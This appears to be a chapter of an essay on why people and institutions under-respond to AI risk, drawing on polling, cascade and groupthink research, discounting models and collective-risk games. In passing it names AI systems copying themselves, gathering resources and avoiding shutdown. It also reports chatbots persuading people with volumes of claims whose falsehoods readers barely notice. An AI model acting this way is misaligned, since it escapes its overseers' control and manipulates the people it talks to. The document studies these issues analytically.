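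Only some topics divide people this way. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) examined American survey data on six scientific subjects. The best-educated liberals and conservatives were the furthest apart on subjects including climate change and human evolution, but there was little sign of this on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. So a new technology can stay out of party politics, though this may not last. In an experiment published in 2009 by Kahan and colleagues, people with different cultural outlooks held similar views of nanotechnology until they read balanced information about its risks and benefits, and then their views moved apart.

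### When people copy each other

Groups can also reach the wrong conclusion without any political motive. Suppose engineers take turns saying whether a new AI system is safe to release. Each has privately run a test that is right two times in three, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results. Before any tests, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It is in fact unsafe.

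The first engineer has only her own test result, so she reports it. If the second engineer's result matches her verdict, he repeats it. If his result differs, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he reports his own result. The chance that both tests are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

When that happens, the third engineer has heard "safe" twice. Each verdict doubles the odds that the system is safe, which makes them 4 to 1. If her own test indicates that it is unsafe, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favour safety. So she approves it too, correctly, given what she knows. But she would have approved it whatever her test showed, so the fourth engineer learns nothing from her verdict. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in. A hundred engineers could approve the release because of two bad tests. Economists call this an information cascade.

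The first two verdicts are both right four times in nine, both wrong one time in nine, and split four times in nine. After a split, the evidence cancels out and the process starts again. Correct cascades are therefore four times as common as mistaken ones, so a fifth of long lines end in error. A single engineer does worse, being wrong a third of the time. But if 101 engineers wrote down their test results before talking and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

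Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the theory of information cascades in 1992. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested it in an experiment that used coloured balls as evidence and paid participants for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have. However, people copy each other less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that participants often stuck with their own information when earlier choices gave them good reason not to. They earned less as a result, but their choices gave later participants new information. In longer experiments by Jacob Goeree and colleagues (2007), cascades often broke and then corrected themselves.

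The theory is a reason to ask how many independent judgements lie behind a consensus. A hundred signatures on an open letter about AI risk are weak evidence if most of the signatories relied on the same few researchers. The confidence of a hundred investors in an AI company is also weak evidence if they are reassured by each other's confidence. Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risk specialists partly guarded against cascades by having panellists give anonymous ratings before seeing anyone else's, but this could not remove the influence they had already had on each other at work.

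The example also shows how little it may take to break a cascade. If the third and fourth engineers published their test results and both results were "unsafe", the odds would be even again.

### Groupthink, authority and looking away

People in an information cascade stay silent about their doubts because they have reasoned that the doubts don't count, while people in groupthink do so to preserve harmony. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in 1972 with a study of foreign policy disasters, including President Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of close-knit groups under stress value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives.

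Janis's theory of groupthink is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. James Esser reviewed 25 years of research on it in 1998 and found that experiments did not consistently show that close-knit groups make worse decisions. He found better evidence that discussion suffers when a leader announces a preference early. Using historical accounts, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) similarly found that faulty procedures predicted groupthink but group closeness did not. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records released later and argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained it better than a desire for harmony.

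Groups also mostly discuss what all their members already know, and the evidence for this related failure is stronger. In a typical experiment, each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has, and the group can identify the best choice only by pooling the unshared facts. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies and found that these groups were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. A company deciding whether to release an AI system could fail the same way if its security team, its safety researchers and its lawyers each knew something worrying but never combined what they knew.

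Authority can also suppress doubts. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. Critics have since found signs in Milgram's archives that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. In a less famous variation, two experimenters gave contradictory instructions and nobody continued to the end, which suggests that visible disagreement among experts can make people more willing to refuse.

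The psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay studied a milder form of deference in "On the Perpetuation of Ignorance" (2012). They proposed that people who find a problem hard to understand feel dependent on the government, which leads them to trust it and then to avoid information that might disturb that trust. In one of the five studies, some Canadians read a simple account of the economy and others read a complicated one. Those who read the complicated account felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy, and were less interested in learning about it. In another study, people who felt they knew little about oil supplies became even more reluctant to learn when they read that a shortage was close.

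AI is hard to understand and possibly urgent, so the theory predicts that people will leave it to the authorities. But the studies had modest samples and predate the wide adoption of preregistration, which stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data. The theory also requires people to trust the authorities, and American polls on AI don't show that trust.

### What the public thinks in 2026

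A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. People who trust nobody with a problem might still avoid learning about it, but Shepherd and Kay's explanation, which depends on trust, would not apply to them.

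American opinion on AI has begun to divide by party, and Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more worried side. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 14 (Republicans higher) |
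| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 14 (Republicans higher) |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 13 (Republicans higher) |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 9 (Republicans higher) |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 1 (Democrats higher) |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 7 (Democrats higher) |

The partisan gap in concern about AI is half what it was in 2021, but it has grown since last year. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it has barely changed among moderates in both parties.

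Identity-protective reasoning would produce this pattern, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down and committed partisans should be the quickest to adopt their side's position. But a Democrat who distrusts Trump may have good reason to worry more about AI while he is in charge of regulating it. The polls are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The survey used an online panel rather than a random sample, so the levels are less reliable than Pew's. Supporters of the two parties can apparently switch positions on how far they trust a technology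 and still want much the same policy.

The size of the partisan gap varies with the question. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In an AP-NORC poll released in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, a gap of about 25 points. The two polls are weak evidence that the gap grew over the summer, because different pollsters with different questions and samples often disagree by several points. Pew's series is a better guide to the trend because it repeats one question.

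Majorities in both parties agree on some aims of AI policy. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many want it to protect workers. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But these questions don't mention any costs, and supporters of "strict" regulation may have different rules in mind.

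Republicans and Democrats agree less when other goals are involved. Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats give more to the environment. The Fox News poll also asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats said yes, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone. A government could have broad public support for controlling AI at home and still face a divided electorate over a treaty.

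Opinion also varies between countries, mainly with wealth. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% of adults in 18 high-income countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in 18 middle-income countries. More people in middle-income countries were unsure (34% against 22%), so part of the gap is uncertainty rather than optimism. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that concern has also risen in some countries since 2025, with the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI up nine points in Sweden and eight in Poland.

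A Gallup survey from about the same time seems to contradict Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry was high in Western countries. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the questions. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and a median of 41% did. Many of them might well report positive feelings if asked differently. These views can be quite mixed. South Koreans, for example, are among the most likely to predict job losses from AI but among the least likely to be mainly concerned about it.

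People also disagree about who should regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that across 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. A year earlier, in 25 other countries, the EU came first and China last. Because the two surveys covered different countries, they don't show that trust has shifted towards China.

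### Why experts still disagree after long discussion

Disagreement about AI risk can persist even when well-informed people discuss it at length. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow the gap by bringing together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, in an adversarial collaboration. They spent weeks reading, debating and trying to find out where their views differed. "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024) reports that neither group moved much. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one.

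The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was likely to reduce the disagreement only slightly. The two groups expected fairly similar things in the near term, so they had few conflicting predictions to test by 2030.

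The two groups were also much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave about 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world can change. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence for any claim that the world would end this century. The worried group thought that building something more capable than humans was itself strong evidence. The institute had picked 22 people from opposite ends of the debate, so people with less settled views might converge more.

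Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same question without needing the experts' cooperation. They used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026, and to sort each guest's premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find where they conflicted, and set aside any conflict that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved.

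On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of these basic disagreements, forecasts 26% and values 11%. Claims about current facts made up 39% of what the guests said but only 19% of what they disagreed about. In the debate over jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the disagreements. Values accounted for about a third of the disagreements over AI companions, though the researchers had too few arguments on that topic to be sure it differed from the others.

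The main example is the disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and thinks that helpful AI systems will counter harmful ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and argues that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

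Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented, but it is harder to be sure that the models classified the disagreements correctly. Podcast guests may also keep quiet about their values or be unaware of them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers many unstated premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's project, which gave participants months to reveal hidden values, also found disagreement mainly about causes and forecasts.

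### Facts, values and interests

One way to separate these kinds of disagreement is to suppose that both sides accept the same forecast. Disputes about what will happen would then disappear, leaving those in which the two sides want different things. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. In the podcast analysis, they disagree partly about cause and effect, namely whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will correct itself. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms, which a shared forecast would not settle.

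Groups can also disagree because their interests differ. A truck driver and a shareholder in a self-driving company could agree on every forecast, share an idea of fairness and still want opposite laws, because one stands to lose a job and the other to make money. Bargaining, for instance over compensation, can sometimes settle such a dispute when more evidence would not. It is hard to identify interests from podcast transcripts, since people seldom defend a policy by saying it will make them rich. They are more likely to present an interest as a forecast, and motivated reasoning may lead them to believe that forecast.

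Experts mostly disagree about causes and forecasts. Evidence can resolve such disagreements, but some of it will arrive only when the predicted event happens. If Yampolskiy is right that an existential failure allows no recovery, waiting to see who was right is dangerous. Governments may have to act while experts still disagree, and how much risk to accept in the meantime does depend on values. Koçak and colleagues also warn that today's disagreements over forecasts may harden into conflicts of identity. The growing gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans may be an early sign of this among the public.

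### How AI changes what people believe

AI systems themselves now take part in arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first experiment, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

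Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. They had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate test with real money, an AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

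The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and people could barely tell when a partner was telling them falsehoods. Because the limit changed speed, length and number of claims together, it doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference.

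When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid to take part, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's long political messages. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and repeated conversations could sustain the effect.

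*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that attacks on a chatbot's political neutrality make it less persuasive. This would protect people from manipulation by a system they distrust, but it would also make chatbots less useful for correcting false beliefs, especially if each party came to trust only its own chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could influence public debate by deciding which positions its chatbot will argue for. AI regulation is an obvious case because the companies that build chatbots have a financial stake in it.

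Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that AI produces more information and complexity than people and institutions can process, and that overloaded institutions then govern AI badly, which adds to the overload. He also thinks AI could help, for instance by summarising and filtering information.

The loop is plausible, but Lahlou offers no new data for it, and one of his examples is weak. He cites targeted misinformation by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica in the Brexit referendum, but Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had not been involved beyond some early enquiries. Rutgers' survey suggests a somewhat different problem. Among people who use AI every day, 82% say they understand the basics of how it works, but when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right, compared with 48% for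 all respondents. These people don't seem to feel overwhelmed, and they are more confident than their answers justify.

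## Short time horizons in politics and business

People who agree that a danger is real can still put off dealing with it, because precautions cost money now and the harm they prevent comes later. Economists use a discount rate to describe how much less weight someone gives to later costs and benefits. At 4% a year, 104 next year is worth the same as 100 today, and a benefit *t* years away is worth its full amount divided by 1.04ᵗ.

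Some discounting is reasonable, since money spent on a precaution could have earned a return elsewhere. But even a low rate has large effects over long periods. At 4% a year, a harm a century away counts for about a fiftieth of the same harm today.

Someone who discounts at a constant rate makes consistent plans. If they decide today to pay for a precaution next year, they will still want to pay when next year comes, unless something else has changed. Many people aren't like this. They give extra weight to whatever happens now, which economists call present bias. The usual way to describe it is the beta-delta model, which the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997:

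value today = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the cost or benefit today and *u*₁ is the one a year from now. The ordinary discount factor, δ, is about 0.96 at a rate of 4%. The present-bias factor, β, reduces all future costs and benefits by the same proportion, whether they are one year away or thirty. When β is 1, there is no present bias.

### A good policy that fails

Suppose a policy costs 1 now and averts a loss of 3 in year 6.

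| Who is deciding | Calculation | Value of the averted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who discounts at 4% a year | 3 ÷ 1.04⁶ | 2.37 |
| The same person with a present-bias factor of 0.5 | 2.37 × 0.5 | 1.19 |
| A politician with that bias and a 40% chance of still being in office | 1.19 × 0.4 | 0.47 |

The first two, but not the politician, would adopt the policy, because the averted loss is worth more to them than the cost of 1.

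A factor of 0.5 is a much stronger bias than most experiments find. In 2021, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined studies in which people divided rewards between earlier and later dates, and estimated an average factor between 0.95 and 0.97. But the politician would reject the policy even without present bias, since 2.37 × 0.4 is 0.95. The calculation assumes that politicians value an averted loss only if they are still in office to take the credit. Politicians who cared about the country, or about how historians will write about them, would value it more.

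### What voters reward

Politicians have less reason to look ahead if voters don't reward them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using county-level data from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated federal spending on relief, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control, and looked at whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more on each there. They controlled for each county's usual politics, national swings and disaster damage.

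Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it was a very good investment. The researchers estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, a return of about $7 per dollar. Counting later cycles too, and allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out, they put the total return at about $15 per dollar.

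Given the margin of error on the 0.105% figure, each dollar could have returned anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle. These returns are also averages, and the next project would probably return less if the government had already done the most urgent ones. Even so, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but discounting of the future doesn't explain their results well. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes, and relief didn't win noticeably more votes when it came in the last year before an election. Votes depended instead on who received the money. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for whole communities, such as help with clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending also benefits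 communities, so voters may neglect it because nobody gets a cheque, or because they don't notice the floods it prevents.

Voters may have rewarded a programme that made preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in the counties containing those communities than elsewhere, though the researchers could not rule out other causes.

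If voters respond to AI as they do to floods, rewarding relief more than prevention, a government would gain more votes by compensating people who lost their jobs to AI than by preventing an accident. This extrapolates from familiar disasters to an unfamiliar one. Voters can also want a precaution but fail to reward it because they don't remember who paid for it.

### When governments do invest in the future

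Governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares how the United States and Britain prepared their public pensions for an ageing population. In 1977, US politicians passed what was then the country's largest peacetime tax increase, which initially cost workers and employers over 0.4% of GDP a year. In 1983 they raised taxes again and cut some benefits. Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform in Britain imposed almost no short-term costs. It mainly cut the pensions of future retirees, and the cuts to earnings-related pensions took full effect only in 2010.

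One might have expected the opposite, because Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and a divided opposition, so she could risk being unpopular. The American reforms needed the approval of both houses of Congress and a president whose re-election was far from certain. The United States had many more veto players than Britain, meaning people or bodies whose consent is needed to change a policy.

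Jacobs explains this through organised groups, such as employers' associations and trade unions, which follow long-term policy more closely than most voters do. Such a group will pay now to avoid a larger loss later, but it would rather shift the loss to someone else. In Britain, employers and other allies of the government could shift it to future pensioners, whose defenders had little power to stop them. In the United States, each side had enough allies in government to stop the other from doing this, so both had a reason to accept costs now. He adds that politicians also need some protection from angry voters, without which a system with many veto players will probably do nothing.

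By the same reasoning, an AI developer that expects the public to bear the cost of an accident will resist paying to prevent one. It may accept the expense if courts or regulators have stopped it from passing that cost to the public. However, the pension cases are weak evidence for a prediction about AI, because they come from a few countries and one area of policy. AI is also much harder to forecast than the number of pensioners.

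*Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) identifies three obstacles to policies that impose costs now for later benefits. They are electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting results, and the limited ability of institutions to stop groups from shifting costs onto others. Even pension forecasts can be badly wrong. The 1983 reform was supposed to keep Social Security solvent until about 2060, but its trustees now expect the reserves to run out in the first half of the 2030s. Politicians asked to impose costs for AI safety have far less evidence on which to base a forecast.

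### A game with future generations

Voters who don't reward preparedness might not care about the future. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested how much people will give up for strangers who come after them and can never return the favour. They recruited Americans online, paid them 50 cents to take part and let them earn up to a dollar more in the Intergenerational Goods Game.

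Each generation of five people shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five generations on average. If a generation took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next one. If it took more, the pool did not refill and every later generation earned nothing. A fair share was therefore 10 units. Taking 20 doubled a player's earnings and could harm only later generations.

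The researchers started 20 pools in which players decided individually. Although 68% of players took 10 units or fewer, the pools soon ran out. Only four of the 18 games that reached a second generation still had a full pool, and this fell to two in the third generation and none in the fourth. In most groups, a minority of players had taken enough to ruin the pool for everyone after them.

In another 20 games, each of the five players proposed an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games. Arithmetic explains much of this result, because the median is fair whenever at least three of the five proposals are fair. If each player has a 68% chance of choosing a fair share, independently of the others, all five will do so only about 15% of the time, but at least three will do so about 81% of the time.

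Voting also changed people's choices, with 88% now proposing a fair share. The researchers argue that many people will make a sacrifice only if others do too, and that a binding vote assures them nobody in their group can take more. The vote succeeded because most players were willing to give something up. A purely selfish player would still have voted to take 20, since the refilled pool was no use to them.

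Voting also had to bind everyone to work well. In a third set of games, the vote bound only three of the five players, and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual decisions to simulate longer games. After 15 generations, 84% of pools survived when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5% did when it bound three. Voting that bound everyone held up fairly well when the game became harder. Cutting the chance of another generation by ten percentage points made a pool about 5 percentage points less likely to survive, and cutting the amount a group could safely take by ten units made it about 15 percentage points less likely.

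The game was much simpler than politics. Players risked less than a dollar and knew exactly how much they could take without harming anyone. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed a quiz on the rules, nearly half of those who tried. They report that, across 128 countries, more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, but this correlation could have other causes.

The result is still evidence that people care about the future. Players saw in advance how their choice would affect the next group, whereas a voter in a US county may never hear that the government has strengthened a levee. This suggests that the problem in elections is more inattention than indifference, so telling voters what a precaution achieved might help. Some countries have tried giving future generations a representative in government.

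### Investors and AI companies

Companies can also have short time horizons, and the leading AI developers depend on investors for enormous sums. In late 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing and might file in the second half of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had hired lawyers for a listing that could come in 2026. Critics worry that shareholders who want quick growth will discourage the companies from spending time on safety.

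Research on companies in general gives this worry some support. In a survey of 401 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005), about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew, often because the market had fallen. After going public, companies produced less influential inventions and lost many of their best inventors, though they also bought more inventions from outside.

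Other studies conflict. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invest less than similar private ones. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used tax returns and found that listed companies invest more, particularly in research. None of these studies measured safety work, and a company could spend heavily on research while cutting back on testing.

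Investors have set a deadline for at least one AI developer. SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in March 2025, on terms that let it reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, completed a restructuring that October. The deadline was for changing the company's legal structure, though, and doesn't show that OpenAI tested any model less carefully.

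The claim that investors make AI developers less careful is mostly asserted rather than shown, though some of the people making it are well placed to know. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days, but its sources blamed competition with other developers, which would give OpenAI a reason to hurry even without outside investors.

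Investors who fund years of losses are willing to wait for profit, but they may still want rapid progress, because a company's expected profits in ten years can depend on what it releases this year. Listing on a stock exchange could make a company more cautious, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements about risk. To find out whether investors' desire for progress or the risk of lawsuits has the stronger effect, researchers would need to compare testing times and release decisions before and after funding rounds and listings, but companies keep most of those records private.

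### Whether short-termism feeds on itself

A society that keeps neglecting prevention might lose the ability to do it. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI systems built to hold people's attention will keep governments busy with visible crises. In Sahoo's account, experts in prevention will leave or lose their skills, and officials will hand more decisions to AI, which weakens human expertise further. Sahoo treats this as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their institutions little by little as AI takes over more of the work of running them.

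Relying on AI could plausibly erode people's skills, since skills tend to fade when people stop using them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

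The paper's model is much less convincing. It describes human capacity to challenge AI decisions, *C*, with this equation:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

*D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. Nothing in the equation can make capacity, *C*, grow. Even if a government hired and trained thousands of experts, *C* would at best stay the same. Sahoo finds that capacity falls past a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 8 to 50 years under other assumptions about the rates. He considers this result robust because it always happens, but steady decline is built into the equation. The paper also reports that a full set of reforms would allow capacity to recover, which this equation cannot produce.

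The historical evidence also has problems. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that its share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was around a twentieth of the total, far below 86%. The percentages may instead be shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. The paper doesn't list the programmes counted as prevention, so readers can't check the fall in dollars either.

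Its suggestions for what to measure are more useful. They include how long prevention experts stay in their jobs and how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. Governments could start collecting those figures now, and a rise in either would count against the theory.

### If advanced AI is only a few years away

Short time horizons may seem irrelevant if the danger is close. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a harm five years away still counts for 82% of its full weight, so ordinary discounting can't explain ignoring it. A president early in a four-year term might also expect to be in office when it happens.

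The objection holds for discounting at a constant rate. It is weaker against present bias, which shrinks a harm next year by the same factor as a harm in thirty years. It also doesn't address the American disaster results, in which voters failed to reward even preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term.

Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive makes it even easier to postpone action. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of arriving each year and would cause a loss of 3. A policy that costs 1 would prevent that loss if it were already in place. The table shows the policy's net benefit as judged today, using a 4% discount rate.

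| | Act now | Plan to act next year |
|---|---|---|
| **No present bias** | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| **Present-bias factor of 0.5** | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Someone without present bias acts now. The biased person agrees that acting now is better than never acting, but would rather act next year. If the danger hasn't arrived by then, they face the same choice and put it off again. The chance that the danger arrives within six years is about 47%.

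If the date of the danger were known, this person would act late rather than never. If everyone knew that the danger would arrive in year 6, the biased person could wait until year 5 but would then act, because the burden of acting would be 1 and the loss would feel like 1.44. That would be soon enough only if the policy worked within a year. When the date is uncertain, there is never an obvious last moment to act. Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, so an official who wants to wait can always find a respectable forecast to justify waiting.

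This model describes how officials might think, but it doesn't prove that they have delayed AI policy for this reason. Waiting can also be sensible, because next year's evidence may show that the danger is smaller than it seemed or that a different policy would work better. One way to distinguish sensible waiting from the kind the model describes is to ask officials what they are waiting to learn and what they would do once they knew, since those who are waiting for evidence should be able to answer.

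## Why groups fail to avert a danger they all recognise

People can agree that a danger is real, care about the future and still fail to prevent a disaster, because each would rather others made the sacrifices. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game for studying free-riding when everyone faces the same disaster. Other researchers have since adapted the game dozens of times.

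### The collective-risk dilemma

Six strangers each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, they anonymously pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund, then see what the others paid. Nobody gets their contributions back. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that all six lose it. The players know this chance from the start.

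A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in total, so each player keeps €20 if everybody pays it. If nobody pays anything, each player has €40 and some chance of keeping it.

| Chance of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

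The failures at 10% make sense, because players who ignored the danger could expect €16 more than players who averted it. At 50% the two choices pay the same on average, though a cautious person should prefer a certain €20 to a coin toss for €40. The worrying result is at 90%, where half the groups failed even though everyone knew that cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing.

When the risk of loss is 90%, everyone paying €20 and everyone paying nothing are both equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing their own choice alone. Suppose the other five players will each pay €20. If I also pay €20, the fund meets its target and I keep my remaining €20. If I pay nothing, the fund falls short and I can expect to keep only €4 on average, so I should pay. But if the other five will pay nothing, even my entire €40 would leave the fund €80 short, so I should pay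 nothing and take the 10% chance of keeping my €40.

This makes the 90% version resemble an assurance game, except that players are also tempted to pay less than a fair share and let the others make up the difference. If one player pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each. They keep €16, which is much better than €4, while the free-rider keeps €40. With two free-riders, the remaining four must pay €30 each and keep €10. With three, the others would have to give up everything, so they do better to stop paying, and everyone loses. Refusing to pay therefore benefits a player only if no more than two players do it.

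A group that narrowly misses the target is worse off than one that doesn't try. If it collects €118, it has paid almost the full amount needed to avert the disaster but still faces a 90% chance of it.

### Inequality and promises

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added differences in wealth to the game and let some groups communicate. It involved 240 German students and a 50% chance of loss. A computer decided what each player paid in the first three rounds. In equal groups, every player paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so the "poor" players entered the fourth round with €28 each and the "rich" ones with €40. After the third and seventh rounds, players in half the groups could also announce how much they intended to pay, though these pledges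 were not binding.

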